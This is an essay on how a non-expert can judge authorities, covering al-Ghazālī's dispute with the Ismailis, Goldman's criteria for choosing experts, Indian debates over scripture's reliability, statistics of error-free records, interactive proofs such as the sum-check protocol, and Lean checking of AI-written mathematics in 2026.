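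They could not solve this problem by appealing to a miracle. In *Deliverance from Error* (translated 1980), the story of his search for truth, al-Ghazālī imagines the Imam raising a doubter's father from the dead to prove his honesty. The doubter would still have to know how a miracle differs from magic, and that God was not using this one to lead people astray. Al-Ghazālī adds that Jesus's miracles did not convince everyone, and that only subtle reasoning can answer the difficulties such miracles raise.

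These replies refute the claim that reason is worthless, but the Ismailis may have claimed only that it is not enough. Daftary describes Ḥasan as holding that reason is "inadequate", and *The Doctrine of Ta‘lim or Authoritative Teaching of Imam* (2017), an Ismaili blog article, says that on Ḥasan's account reasoning also supports the Imam's claim. A person can consistently use reason to discover that he needs a guide. This may be why the later Sunni theologian Fakhr al-Dīn al-Rāzī thought that al-Ghazālī's separate reply to *The Four Chapters* did not adequately answer it.

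Al-Ghazālī had considered this milder position and agreed with much of it. He accepted that people need teachers, but said that in subjects like arithmetic the teacher may be the worst of sinners, because a pupil who has followed the proof no longer depends on him. He held, however, that people can learn about the afterlife only from an infallible prophet or from reliable reports of what he said. In the *Deliverance* he scolded other Sunnis for losing debates by denying that anyone needs an infallible teacher. He thought they should have said that they already had one, Muhammad. If the Ismailis objected that Muhammad was dead, Sunnis could answer, "your teacher is absent". This was a fair reply by the time he wrote it, because Ḥasan's followers had had no accessible imam since the killing of Imam Nizar in Cairo in 1095.

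So both sides used reason to find a guide and then trusted the guide about other things. Al-Ghazālī wanted reason to establish only that God exists and that Muhammad told the truth. He therefore had to answer his own question of why reason, if it can settle those two points, cannot settle the rest.

In the *Infamies*, al-Ghazālī rested Muhammad's truthfulness on miracles and taunted the Ismailis because their Imam had none. In *The Correct Balance*, a dialogue with an Ismaili, he relied on a different kind of proof, which he illustrated with three men who claim to know the Qur'an by heart. The first says that his master authorised him and that a famous reciter authorised his master's master. The second turns a stick into a snake. The third recites the whole Qur'an. The Ismaili agrees that the third has given the best proof, since turning a stick into a snake does not show that a man has memorised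 the Qur'an. Al-Ghazālī said that he had come to believe Muhammad in the same way, by testing what the Qur'an teaches against sound rules of inference and finding that it agreed. He quoted the saying "know the truth and you will know its possessors".

This is a much better test than a miracle, but a prophet, unlike the reciter, does not demonstrate everything he claims to be able to do. A listener who has followed a prophet's reasoning about God has not checked what he says about the punishments of the next life. Reason may have no access to such matters, but then al-Ghazālī is trusting Muhammad about them because of his record on other subjects.

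Al-Ghazālī himself raised the objection that an Ismaili could also ask him how he knew that reasoning was reliable. If he knew it by reasoning, he would have to know that this reasoning was sound, and so on without end. He answered that a man who has followed a road and arrived at the Ka‘ba, the shrine in Mecca, knows that it is the road to the Ka‘ba. But a pilgrim can recognise the Ka‘ba when he gets there, whereas a man who has reasoned his way to a falsehood may also feel that he has arrived. Al-Ghazālī pointed to Euclid, whose conclusions nobody can doubt once he has grasped the premises, but he admitted that the premises are harder to see in theology.

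He was more candid about this in the *Deliverance*. He recalled that for nearly two months he could not trust even truths such as "ten is more than three." No argument could cure him, because any argument would have had to start from the kind of truths he doubted. He wrote that he recovered when God cast a light into his breast, so he came to rely on reason again without first proving it reliable.

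### Choosing a doctor

The best answer to Chillingworth and al-Ghazālī is that choosing a guide can be easier than doing the guide's work. A man who cannot treat his own fever may still be able to find out which doctor has cured other people's.

Al-Ghazālī used this comparison himself. In *The Correct Balance*, a layman is troubled because the founders of the schools of Islamic law disagree. Al-Ghazālī tells him to decide which founder is best and follow him, as he would choose among physicians if he were ill. Likewise, a traveller who cannot work out the direction of Mecca should look for the person who knows most about the signs and pray in the direction that person gives. Al-Ghazālī did not think these guides were infallible. He held that God gives a man who judges carefully two rewards if he is right and one if he is wrong.

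He also noticed that even an infallible Imam would not spare people this sort of choice. A villager who went to ask the Imam which way to face in prayer would miss the prayer time, and a man with an urgent legal question might die before the messenger got back. In practice, both would have to ask one of the Imam's missionaries, and nobody claimed that the missionaries were infallible.

Hugh Cressy, who wished that Catholics would drop the word "infallibility", made the same argument against Chillingworth in *Exomologesis* (1647), his account of why he had joined the Roman Church. Cressy granted that a convert must use his own reason to find the true Church, but denied that this meant he could use it to settle every disputed doctrine. He thought that finding the Church was the easier task, and that a convert who had found it could take its word for the rest.

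Cressy's comparison with choosing a doctor is a good answer to Chillingworth, but it supports only following a Church that knows more than the convert does. A patient needs to know only that a doctor is more likely to be right than he is himself, or than another doctor, and he can go to someone else if he gets worse. He doesn't need to know that the doctor never makes mistakes, which would take far more evidence than a few recoveries. To show that the Church cannot err, Cressy would need a kind of evidence that patients never have about doctors.

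### What a novice can go by

The American philosopher Alvin Goldman examined the patient's problem in *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001). He considered a novice who knows too little about a subject to judge it himself and gets opposite answers from two experts. Goldman listed five kinds of evidence that might help: the experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, the verdicts of people who assess experts, signs of interest or bias, and the experts' past results.

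Suppose the town's adviser tells the traveller that the bridge is safe, and the next town's adviser tells him that it isn't. If he listens to them argue, he will not understand what they say about the strain on oak beams, but Goldman thought he might notice that one of them answers every objection while the other keeps changing the subject. This evidence is useful but risky, since some people are better at debating, and an honest engineer may need a day to think of the right reply.

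The traveller could ask who trained the guides. Goldman counted degrees and licences as evidence because they record what other experts thought. But the traveller then has to trust the examiners, and he may know even less about them. Al-Ghazālī's Ismaili made the same complaint about the licensed reciter, and said that errors are more likely when the chain of masters is long.

He could also ask what each adviser stands to gain. If the adviser who calls the bridge safe also collects the toll, he should discount her opinion somewhat. But she may still be right, and the other adviser may have no stake but know nothing about bridges. If everyone who understands bridges earns a living from tolls, he will find no neutral expert to compare her with.

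Goldman thought that past results might be the best evidence of all. A novice who cannot follow an astronomer's calculations can still see whether a predicted eclipse happens. But some answers can never be checked this way, so he may have results on only some of the questions he cares about.

A novice who has several of these kinds of evidence can often make a sensible choice. But all five can mislead him, and Goldman asked only which of two experts deserves more trust.

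### When advisers agree

Churches have valued agreement more than any other kind of evidence. Tertullian relied on it when he argued, in a passage Chillingworth quotes in section 147, that churches which had erred would have differed from one another.

Suppose two advisers are each right 90 per cent of the time, each question has ten equally tempting wrong answers, and the advisers' errors are independent, meaning that one is no more likely to err when the other does. Out of 1,000 questions, on average, both will be right on 810 and both wrong on 10, but they will give the same wrong answer on only one. When they agree, they are therefore right 99.9 per cent of the time.

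A yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer, so two advisers who are both wrong will agree. Suppose the traveller thinks the bridge equally likely to be safe or unsafe before he asks the same two advisers. They are both right 81 times in 100 and both wrong once, so they agree 82 times. When they agree, the chance that they are right is 81 out of 82, or 98.8 per cent.

Now suppose that one adviser errs in 60 per cent of the cases where the other does. Each is still wrong ten times in 100, but they are wrong together six times and right together 86 times. They therefore agree 92 times, and are right in 93.5 per cent of those cases. When they agree, they are now more than five times as likely to be wrong, although each is as accurate as before.

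| Share of one adviser's errors that the other also makes | How often they agree | Chance that they are right when they agree |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (independent) | 82% | 98.8% |
| 30% | 86% | 96.5% |
| 60% | 92% | 93.5% |
| 100% | 100% | 90% |

Advisers who agree most often provide the weakest evidence by agreeing, so a novice who is impressed by agreement will be most impressed by the wrong advisers.

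Goldman explained this with Bayes' rule. The weight of the second adviser's agreement depends on how likely she is to agree if the first is right, divided by how likely she is to agree if the first is wrong. If their errors are independent, this ratio is 0.9 ÷ 0.1, or 9. With the 60 per cent overlap it is about 1.6. If she is a disciple who repeats whatever the first adviser says, it is exactly 1, and even a thousand such disciples add no evidence. Her agreement can be useful without her being wholly independent, as long as she is less likely to agree with a mistake than with the truth.

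With many advisers, complete agreement can be a bad sign. Suppose that six questions in 100 mislead every adviser, perhaps because they all learned from the same faulty book, and that each adviser independently gets 4 per cent of the rest wrong. A single adviser is then right about 90 per cent of the time. When two agree, the chance that they are right is 93 per cent, but it falls to 91 per cent when ten agree and 67 per cent when fifty do. Fifty people who make occasional independent mistakes will seldom all give the right answer, so when none of them dissents, the faulty book becomes a more likely explanation. It would be reassuring if two of the fifty dissented, because the book would have misled all fifty.

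The Ismailis argued that unity is a mark of truth, because five and five have one true sum and countless false ones. They said that a million believers in the Imam all said the same thing, while people who relied on reason split into sects. Al-Ghazālī answered in *The Correct Balance* that although every truth is one, something can be one without being true, just as something can be long and speckled like a snake and yet be a rope. In the *Infamies* he added that believers in an infallible Imam did not agree about who he was. Some said that he was in hiding, some that he did not exist yet, and some that the caliph al-Ḥākim, who had vanished decades earlier, was still alive. The Ismailis replied that these people were fools who did not belong to their group. But any group looks unanimous if it leaves out everyone who disagrees, and al-Ghazālī said that on those terms his own group never contradicted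 itself either.

He could have added that a million people who take their doctrine from one Imam count as only one witness to its truth. Tertullian's argument has a similar weakness, because a doctrine taught in Africa, Gaul and Syria could have come from either an apostle or a persuasive bishop of the next generation. Churches also wrote to one another and expelled people who disagreed. Their agreement is good evidence that somebody handed the doctrine down, but weaker evidence that it was true.

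Al-Ghazālī came close to the right test when he discussed reports of what the Imam had claimed for himself. He wrote that reports from a large crowd do not give certainty if its members share a purpose that might lead them to invent the same story, and he suspected that the missionaries shared one. He also wrote that reports from one or two people can give certainty if we know they have no common purpose.

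His test detects conspiracies, but people can share errors without conspiring. Two advisers who have never met will both misjudge the bridge if they measure it with rods from the same workshop that have the same flaw, and two AI models may repeat the same mistake because they learned from similar text. The traveller can ask where the advisers studied, what instruments they use and who pays them, and the answers may give him grounds for suspicion. If they do not, he still cannot tell how often the advisers are wrong together until he has compared their answers on questions he can check himself.

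## Does a good record on checkable matters justify trust on uncheckable ones?

The traveller can check what the adviser tells him about bridges by looking, and about fevers by waiting, but he cannot check what she tells him about the next life. Alvin Goldman thought that past results might be a novice's best evidence about an expert. Indian philosophers argued for centuries about whether a good record on checkable matters is also a reason to believe what a source teaches about uncheckable ones, because their scriptures dealt with both.

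### The argument from medicine

The Mīmāṃsā school held that the Veda was reliable because nobody had composed it. The rival Nyāya school regarded it as testimony, only as reliable as whoever had spoken it. Freschi (2012) explains in *Nyāya approach to the validity of Sacred Texts* that Nyāya philosophers therefore had to show that the Veda's author was reliable. Praśastapāda, of the allied Vaiśeṣika school, also assumed that the Veda was testimony and depended on its speaker's reliability, in a work translated by Jha (1915) in *Padarthadharmasamgraha and Nyayakandali*.

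Gautama, the traditional author of the *Nyāya-sūtra*, did this in a single sentence, sūtra 2.1.68. The Veda is trustworthy because the person who taught it is, he wrote, just as with medical texts and protective spells. Vātsyāyana, who wrote the oldest surviving commentary, expanded this into an argument:

1. People who follow the medical texts get the results that the texts promise. Spells against poison, ghosts and lightning also work.
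2. They work because the seers who taught them knew directly how things are, felt compassion for living beings, and wanted to describe things truthfully.
3. The same seers taught the parts of the Veda about matters nobody can observe, such as which sacrifice leads to heaven.
4. So those parts are trustworthy too.

Vātsyāyana added that people could test some other Vedic passages directly. One passage prescribes a sacrifice for a man who wants to acquire a village, and Vātsyāyana believed that people had seen this work. He also observed that many everyday dealings depend on trusting people who have the three qualities in step 2.

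The argument suits Nyāya's general view of knowledge. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemology in Classical Indian Philosophy* (2011), the school held that people may normally take a cognition to be true without checking it. When they do need to check, one way is to see whether acting on it succeeds. A man who thinks he sees water can walk over and drink it. A patient can likewise test a medicine by taking it. Vātsyāyana denied that such checking starts a regress, since people often check a claim without first checking what they check it with.

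Even the first step needs better evidence than Vātsyāyana gave. Many people recover from snakebite without treatment, because the snake was harmless or injected little venom. If eight in ten would recover anyway, a useless spell will seem to work eight times in ten. Testing the spell requires comparing people who received it with people who didn't.

The sacrifices raise a different problem. Earlier in the same chapter of the *Nyāya-sūtra*, an opponent objects that some men perform the sacrifice for obtaining a son and never have one. Gautama answers that there must have been a defect in the rite, the performer or the materials. That may be true, but if we credit the Veda with every success and attribute every failure to such a defect, its record will be perfect whatever happens.

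Suppose the medicine works. Vātsyāyana explained this by saying that the seers perceived the nature of things directly, and people with that ability might also perceive what happens after death. But the medical texts could also be good because generations of physicians kept the remedies that helped and dropped the ones that killed. That would give us no reason to trust the same physicians about heaven, because the dead don't return to report whether a sacrifice worked. Before we trust a source on a new subject because of its record on an old one, we need to know why it was right about the old one and whether that reason still applies.

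### From a good physician to an omniscient author

Critics of the Nyāya argument objected that an author who is reliable on one subject may be unreliable on another. According to *पौरुषेयत्वे नैयायिकाः*, an online passage about the school's view of the Veda's authorship, Nyāya philosophers tended to respond by equating reliability with omniscience. They treated the medicine's success as evidence of extraordinary knowledge and not just of medical skill, implying that someone who could know all this about medicine could know everything else too.

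An omniscient author would know about heaven as well as medicine, but the medicine gives hardly any support for the claim that the author is omniscient. We would expect good fever cures from an omniscient author, but also from one who knew a great deal about fevers. The cures are evidence against an ignorant author, but they don't help us choose between these two. Omniscience doesn't guarantee honesty either, which is why Vātsyāyana had also required compassion and a wish to tell the truth. An author might have these qualities when he writes about fevers and still think it kinder to invent something comforting about death.

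Jayanta, a Nyāya philosopher in ninth-century Kashmir, gave up the claim that the same authors had produced the medical texts and the Veda. He pointed out that, as was well known, human beings such as the physician Caraka had written the medical texts, whereas he believed that God had composed the Veda. He used medicine only as an example of the general rule that a text is reliable if its author knows the subject and wants to communicate that knowledge. He thought that only God could meet this condition for sacred texts.

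Jayanta's version avoids the objection, but it no longer relies on a track record. Caraka's success with patients can illustrate that knowledgeable and honest authors write reliable texts, but it can't show that the Veda has such an author, so Jayanta had to prove separately that God exists and composed it. Hayes (2009), in *Can human beings receive knowledge from non-human sources*, notes that Nyāya philosophers also had to argue that this God was benevolent and cared about human well-being.

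### Dharmakīrti's rule for scripture

The Buddhist philosopher Dharmakīrti, who lived in the sixth or seventh century, rejected the Veda but had a similar problem with the words of the Buddha. He limited the problem by restricting what people may use scripture for. According to Tillemans's *Scripture, Logic, Language* (1999), he divided things into three classes. People can perceive some things, such as pots and colours. They can't perceive that everything is impermanent, but Dharmakīrti thought they could infer it from known facts. Other matters are beyond both perception and ordinary inference, such as the various heavens and exactly how karma makes acts in one life have results in another.

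Dharmakīrti allowed people to rely on scripture only about this last class, and only if the scripture had passed three tests:

1. Perception does not refute what it teaches about perceptible things.
2. Ordinary inference does not refute what it teaches about things that people can infer.
3. Its teachings about everything else do not contradict one another.

A book that dealt only with heavens would pass the first two tests because it would make no claims that perception or inference could refute. But Dharmakīrti wanted more than an absence of refutations. On Tillemans's reading, he argued inductively that because people find the scripture trustworthy about what they can perceive and infer, they should judge it trustworthy about the rest. He thought that other schools misused scripture when they quoted it to settle questions that reason could decide, such as whether sound is permanent. If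 reason and a Buddhist scripture disagreed on such a question, he held that a Buddhist should follow reason and would not be at fault for rejecting the scripture. By Chillingworth's account, his opponents had resolved beforehand never to follow reason against the Church.

Dharmakīrti's second version of the argument starts from the Buddha's most important teaching, the four noble truths, which say that life involves suffering, that craving causes it, that it can end, and that there is a path to its end. Dharmakīrti believed he could establish these by reasoning, and concluded that the Buddha was also trustworthy about things nobody could check. But the importance of a teaching doesn't make it good evidence about other subjects. A careful observer of human life might discover that craving leads to misery without knowing anything about past lives.

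Hayes doubts that Dharmakīrti had an independent way to verify even the main teaching. Dharmakīrti said that people's habits of thought affect what they experience. In his example, an ascetic sees a woman as a corpse because he has trained himself to, a lecher sees her as an object of desire, and a dog sees her as a meal. He also admitted that people gripped by fear or desire can see things that are not there. Yet he counted the ascetic's vision as accurate, apparently because it agreed with what Buddhists thought reason had shown about the body. Hayes calls this a "disappointing return to dogmatism". The criticism is fair when only people trained in a teaching can confirm it. It has less force against Dharmakīrti's arguments for impermanence, which his Hindu opponents examined.

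Buddhists had reasoned similarly before him. The philosopher Āryadeva advised anyone who doubted the Buddha's statements about inaccessible things to consider his teaching on voidness, the doctrine that nothing has an independent nature of its own. Reason could confirm that teaching, Āryadeva argued, so the doubter should believe the others. In the sixth century his commentator Dharmapāla imagined an outsider objecting that Buddhist scriptures also contained hard-to-believe miracle stories, and gave Āryadeva's answer. He then turned the argument against other schools, saying that they were wrong about matters reason could decide, so nobody could trust them about more difficult ones.

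Dharmapāla's argument against his rivals is better than his argument for the Buddha. If someone gets sums wrong, we have good reason to distrust their astronomy, but plenty of people can add correctly and know no astronomy. When the uncheckable subject is harder than the checkable one, mistakes on the checkable one are strong evidence that a person is unreliable on both, while a good record is much weaker evidence that they can be trusted on the harder one. Even the argument against the rivals shows only that their word gives us little reason to believe their claims about the next life, which could still be true.

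Dharmakīrti conceded that his last step was not strict proof. He called reliance on scripture a kind of inference because, like other inferences, it had not misled people where they could check it. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dharmakīrti* (2011) reports that he thought scripture was always fallible and had "no claim to certainty", unlike a genuine inference. People relied on it because they had no other way to know about what they could not check. Śākyabuddhi, an eighth-century commentator on his work, added that people need scripture to set out on the spiritual path, but that objective facts do not support this use of it.

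This is a sensible position for someone who has to act. A walker who must cross a mountain before dark, and has a map that was accurate in the valley, should follow the map, though he can't be sure that the path it shows on the next ridge exists. But his need to cross doesn't make the map more accurate, and it gives no reason to use the map to someone who hasn't decided to cross. If the walker has two maps that were equally good in the valley and they show different paths on the ridge, their records give him no reason to prefer either. Dharmakīrti thought that the rival scriptures had failed on matters that can be checked. He also recognised that appeals to inaccessible facts would not persuade anyone outside the Buddhist community. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, many of his later followers in India and Tibet forgot his caution and turned his philosophy into a rigid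 defence of the faith.

### Two tests of a prophet

The Bible contains two tests for prophets, one by outcome and one by content. In Deuteronomy 18, Moses tells the Israelites that if a prophet speaks in God's name and his prediction does not come true, God did not send the message. The prophet spoke presumptuously, and they need not fear him. In Deuteronomy 13, Moses considers a prophet who announces a sign or wonder that does happen, then urges the people to worship other gods. They must not listen to that prophet, because God is testing whether they love him.

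The outcome test can expose a false prophet, but Moses does not say that a correct prediction proves a prophet true. He couldn't, because a prophet may be right about the sign and wrong about which god to worship, as in chapter 13. His good record on the checkable matter would then lead people astray on the more important one. Vātsyāyana's argument from medicine does not account for such a person.

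The outcome test also takes time. In Jeremiah 28 the prophet Hananiah announces that God will break the power of Babylon within two years, while Jeremiah tells the people to submit to it. The people had to decide whom to believe before the two years were up. And sometimes a failed prediction does not count. Jonah announced that Nineveh would fall in forty days, the people repented, and God spared the city. Jeremiah 18 explains that God may withdraw a threat if a nation changes its ways. This is reasonable for a warning, but unless a prophet says beforehand which of his predictions are conditional, his followers can excuse any failure by pointing to a change of heart.

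People can apply the content test without waiting for events, but it needs a standard they already accept. Dharmakīrti used perception and reasoning. Moses used the earlier command to worship no other god, which was itself a revelation. His test can therefore protect an accepted religion against a new prophet, but it can't show an outsider that the religion is true, since a worshipper of Baal who applied the same test would have had to reject Moses.

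### How much a clean record proves

Suppose the traveller has checked 300 of the adviser's answers and found no mistakes. Let *p* be her error rate, the chance that any one answer is wrong, and assume for now that it is the same for every answer and that her errors are independent. The chance of *n* correct answers is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If her error rate is 1 per cent, the chance of 300 correct answers is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9 per cent. If her error rate is 2 per cent, the chance is about 0.23 per cent.

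When an authority has passed *n* checks without an error, statisticians often rule out any error rate that would produce such a record less than 5 per cent of the time. The largest remaining rate, *p*, is the 95 per cent upper bound. It is the solution to (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which is close to 3/*n* for large *n*. So 300 checks without an error give an upper bound of about 1 per cent, and lowering it to 0.1 per cent takes about 3,000.

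The traveller may also want to know the chance that her next *m* answers will all be right. For this he needs a prior, meaning an opinion about her error rate before he checked anything. Suppose he thought every rate from 0 to 100 per cent equally likely. The average of (1 − *p*)ⁿ over all those rates is 1/(*n* + 1), so that was his chance of seeing *n* correct answers. His chance of seeing *n* + *m* correct answers was 1/(*n* + *m* + 1). Dividing the second by the first gives the chance that the next *m* are right, given that the first *n* were:

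(*n* + 1) ÷ (*n* + *m* + 1).

When *m* is 1, this is the rule that the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace published in the eighteenth century.

| Checks without an error | 95% upper bound on error rate | Chance that the next answer is right | Chance that the next 1,000 are all right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 91.7% | 1.1% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 96.9% | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 99.7% | 23% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 99.97% | 75% |

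After 300 checks the traveller can be very confident of her next answer, but he should expect at least one mistake in the next thousand. The chance that she makes no mistakes in her next *m* answers falls towards zero as *m* grows, however many answers he has already checked.

Her defenders could object that this prior unfairly rules out infallibility from the start. It spreads the traveller's belief over infinitely many error rates, so it gives zero probability to the rate being exactly zero, and no evidence can raise a probability of zero. Suppose he instead gives a 1 per cent chance to her being infallible and spreads the other 99 per cent evenly over the possible rates as before. An infallible adviser was certain to pass all 300 checks, while one with an unknown error rate had a 1 in 301 chance. The record therefore multiplies the odds of infallibility by 301, from 1 to 99 to about 3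 to 1, which is a probability of about 75 per cent.

How strongly that result supports infallibility depends on the alternatives. Under an even spread, half of the possible advisers are wrong more often than right, and 300 clean checks rule out nearly all the bad ones. But suppose the traveller thinks the adviser is either infallible or wrong once in a thousand answers. An adviser who is wrong once in a thousand has a 74 per cent chance of passing 300 checks, so the same record raises a 1 per cent chance of infallibility only to about 1.3 per cent. The traveller would need about 3,000 clean checks to multiply the odds by 20, or about three million if the alternative were one error in a million.

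A clean record is good evidence that a source is reliable, but poor evidence that it is infallible rather than merely excellent. Anyone who concludes that it is infallible must already have had some other reason to take infallibility seriously, such as an argument that God would provide a guide. The difference between an infallible adviser and one who errs once in a thousand answers hardly matters to a traveller with one question about a bridge. It matters much more when a Church asks people to accept every doctrine it will ever define, because a source with that error rate has only a 37 per cent chance of getting a thousand independent answers all right.

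### From checked answers to unchecked ones

These calculations assumed that every answer is equally likely to be wrong. For unchecked answers, this involves two separate assumptions.

One assumption is that the unchecked cases resemble the checked ones. If the traveller draws 300 answers at random from everything the adviser has said about bridges, the 1 per cent bound applies to the adviser's other answers about bridges. It doesn't apply to her answers about the next life, because none of those could have been in the sample. If 100 of her 1,000 answers concern the next life, she could be wrong about all 100 and right about the other 900. She would then pass every check he made, although one in ten of her answers would be false.

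The sample must also be fair within the subject. If the townspeople remember 300 of her successes and have forgotten 20 failures, her record isn't clean. If they asked her 300 times whether the old bridge was safe, they have checked only one answer.

The traveller can get some evidence about whether her reliability carries over from one subject to another. He could use her record on bridges to predict how well she will do on law, and then check her answers about law. If such predictions keep succeeding for medicine, farming and the weather, he has some reason to expect that she will do well on the next new subject too. But he can only test her this way on subjects where people can discover mistakes, and she may be good at all of them because people have corrected her, which nobody has ever been able to do about the next life.

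The other assumption is that the source doesn't behave differently when it expects a check. A shopkeeper who gives honest weight while the inspector is in the shop may give short weight after he leaves. A swindler may repay several small loans promptly to get a large one. In both cases, people draw a false conclusion from an accurate record. If a dishonest adviser would answer checkable questions just as carefully as an honest one, her correct answers don't show which she is, however many she gives.

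The usual remedy is to check without warning. Suppose the townspeople secretly choose a tenth of her answers at random and check those. If 30 of all her answers are lies, the chance that they miss every lie is 0.9³⁰, or about 4 per cent. Since she can't tell which answers they will check, she can't save her lies for the others. But this works only for questions that somebody could check. When a man asks her what happens after death, she can tell from the question that he won't be able to check her answer while he is alive.

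## Can a weak judge check a stronger source without trusting it?

For some questions, the traveller can test the answer itself without judging the adviser's honesty or skill. In October 1903 the mathematician Frank Nelson Cole gave a talk about the number 2⁶⁷ − 1, which is 147,573,952,589,676,412,927. Mathematicians had known since 1876 that it had smaller factors, but nobody had found them. As the story goes, Cole calculated the number on one blackboard, multiplied 193,707,721 by 761,838,257,287 on another, got the same result, and sat down without saying a word. Finding the two factors had taken him three years of Sundays.

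Anyone who can do long multiplication can repeat Cole's check in half an hour. The check would be just as convincing if he had been a notorious liar or had dreamt the numbers. His audience had to rely on their own fallible arithmetic, but they didn't have to know anything about him. Chillingworth's regress starts when someone asks how we know a source cannot err, and nobody needed to ask that about Cole.

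NP is the class of yes-or-no questions where every "yes" has a short proof that a limited checker can verify. A "no" can be harder to prove. If the adviser says that three colours are enough to colour a map of a hundred counties so that no neighbours match, she can prove it by handing over a coloured map. If she says they are not enough, she may have no similarly short proof, and there are about 5 × 10⁴⁷ colourings to try.

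### Questioning a prover

In 1985 Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff, and independently László Babai, found that a verifier can check more if he asks questions and chooses some of them at random. In an interactive proof, a verifier with limited computing power questions a prover who has unlimited computing power and may lie. An honest prover must be able to convince the verifier of a true claim, and any prover must have only a small chance of convincing him of a false one.

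Suppose the traveller is colour-blind, and the adviser tells him that two balls that look identical to him are different colours. He puts them behind his back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, brings them out and asks her whether he did. If the balls are identical, she can only guess, and has about one chance in a million of being right twenty times in a row. If she is right twenty times in a row, he has excellent evidence that the balls differ in some way, though he still can't see the difference and she might be telling them apart by a scratch.

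In about 1990 Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan found a much more powerful method, the sum-check protocol. It lets a verifier check the total of a huge number of values without adding them up. Take the formula g = 2x³ + xz + yz, where x, y and z can each be 0 or 1. The eight possible combinations give values of g that add up to 12. Suppose the adviser claims this total, and the traveller is willing to calculate g only once. They agree to do all their arithmetic modulo a prime number p, which means keeping only the remainder after dividing by p. With p = 101, the check goes like this:

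1. The adviser adds up g over all values of y and z but leaves x open, and sends the result, 8x³ + 2x + 1. The traveller puts in x = 0 and x = 1 and gets 1 and 11, which add up to 12 as she claimed. He then draws a random number from 0 to 100, say 2, and tells her. Her formula gives 69 at x = 2.
2. She now has to justify 69. She sets x to 2, adds up over z, leaves y open, and sends y + 34. At y = 0 and y = 1 this gives 34 and 35, which add up to 69. He draws 3, where her formula gives 37.
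3. She sets y to 3, leaves z open, and sends 5z + 16. At 0 and 1 this gives 16 and 21, which add up to 37. He draws 6, where her formula gives 46.
4. He calculates g himself at x = 2, y = 3, z = 6. It is 16 + 12 + 18 = 46, so he accepts her total.

Now suppose she claims the total is 13. If she sends the true formula in the first round, its two values will add up to 12 and he will catch her at once. So she has to send a false formula whose values add up to 13, and then defend the value it gives at the number he draws.

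| Round | True formula | Her false formula | Number drawn | True value | Her value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8x³ + 2x + 1 | 8x³ + 3x + 1 | 2 | 69 | 71 |
| 2 | y + 34 | y + 35 | 3 | 37 | 38 |
| 3 | 5z + 16 | 6z + 16 | 6 | 46 | 52 |

Each of her formulas adds up to the number she has to defend, so the traveller notices nothing for three rounds. Then he calculates g, gets 46 instead of the 52 she needs, and rejects her claim.

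She escapes detection only if he draws a number at which her false formula and the true one agree. Two different formulas with no power higher than a cube agree at no more than three numbers modulo p, so her chance in the first round is at most 3/p. The other two rounds involve y and z, which appear in g only to the first power, and the traveller refuses any formula with a higher power than g has. Two different straight-line formulas agree at no more than one number, so her chance in each of these rounds is at most 1/p. Her total chance is therefore at most 5/p, which is about 5 per cent when p is 101 and about two in a billion billion when p is the 19-digit prime 2⁶¹ − 1.

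She must send each formula before he draws the number. If she knew he would draw 2, she could send a false formula that had the right value at 2. For the same reason, the townspeople had to keep secret which of her answers they would check.

The 5/p figure comes entirely from the traveller's own random draws, so unlike an error rate taken from a track record, it does not depend on how honest or skilful she is. The reduction in work also grows quickly with the number of variables. With a hundred variables, he would need only a hundred rounds and one calculation of the formula, instead of adding up about 10³⁰ values.

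Within weeks the Israeli cryptographer Adi Shamir extended this method to prove that IP = PSPACE, meaning that two classes of yes-or-no questions are the same. IP is the class of questions that a verifier can settle by questioning an untrusted prover, if the verifier's own work grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's size. PSPACE is the class of questions that a computer can answer with memory limited in the same way, however long it runs. This class includes the question of whether the first player can force a win from a given position in the board game Hex, on a board of any size. The verifier can be convinced of such a win after a fairly short conversation, whereas a written proof would seem to need a reply to every possible defence.

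The theorem assumes that the prover can answer the verifier's questions, which may take far more computing than any real machine can do. A program that plays Hex superbly could be right that the first player wins but unable to prove it this way. The verifier also needs an exact mathematical question, secret random numbers and correct arithmetic. If the proof succeeds, he learns that the claim is true, but perhaps not why, and not whether the prover will be honest with the next person.

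### Proofs that a computer checks

Mathematicians have mostly used a simpler arrangement, in which the prover writes out every step of an argument and a program checks them all. Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática* describes how Thomas Hales came to want this. In 1998 he and Samuel Ferguson announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, that spheres cannot be stacked more tightly than greengrocers stack oranges. After four years, a panel of twelve referees was only 99 per cent sure that the proof was right. Hales started a project in 2003 to have a computer check it, and finished in 2014.

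Most mathematicians who use a computer to check their proofs now use Lean, a programming language for writing proofs. A large part of the software translates what the user wrote into very small logical steps, and a small part, the kernel, checks each step against fixed rules. Xataka compares the kernel to an auditor who knows nothing about the business but can tell whether the books balance.

In 2026 AI systems began to produce proofs faster than people could read them. On 6 October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with results on 372 problems. About 42 per cent of the main results came with Lean proofs, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). In November the blog of the mathematician Kevin Buzzard's Xena Project, which promotes Lean, put the share of papers with checkable code at about 45 per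 cent. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts after finding that a sign error had ruined an argument in one and a construction that the other two depended on. OpenAI also revised 14 more.

Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *New Math from OpenAI* that all three withdrawn manuscripts came from the group without Lean proofs. Three cases are too few to measure anything, but a wrong sign is the kind of mistake Lean's kernel catches, because the next step no longer follows. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell, thought OpenAI should have announced the Lean-checked manuscripts first, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Buzzard looked at thirty manuscripts in his own field. Seven seemed relevant to him, and only one of those had a Lean proof.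 For the other six, a mathematician had to read the argument or trust OpenAI.

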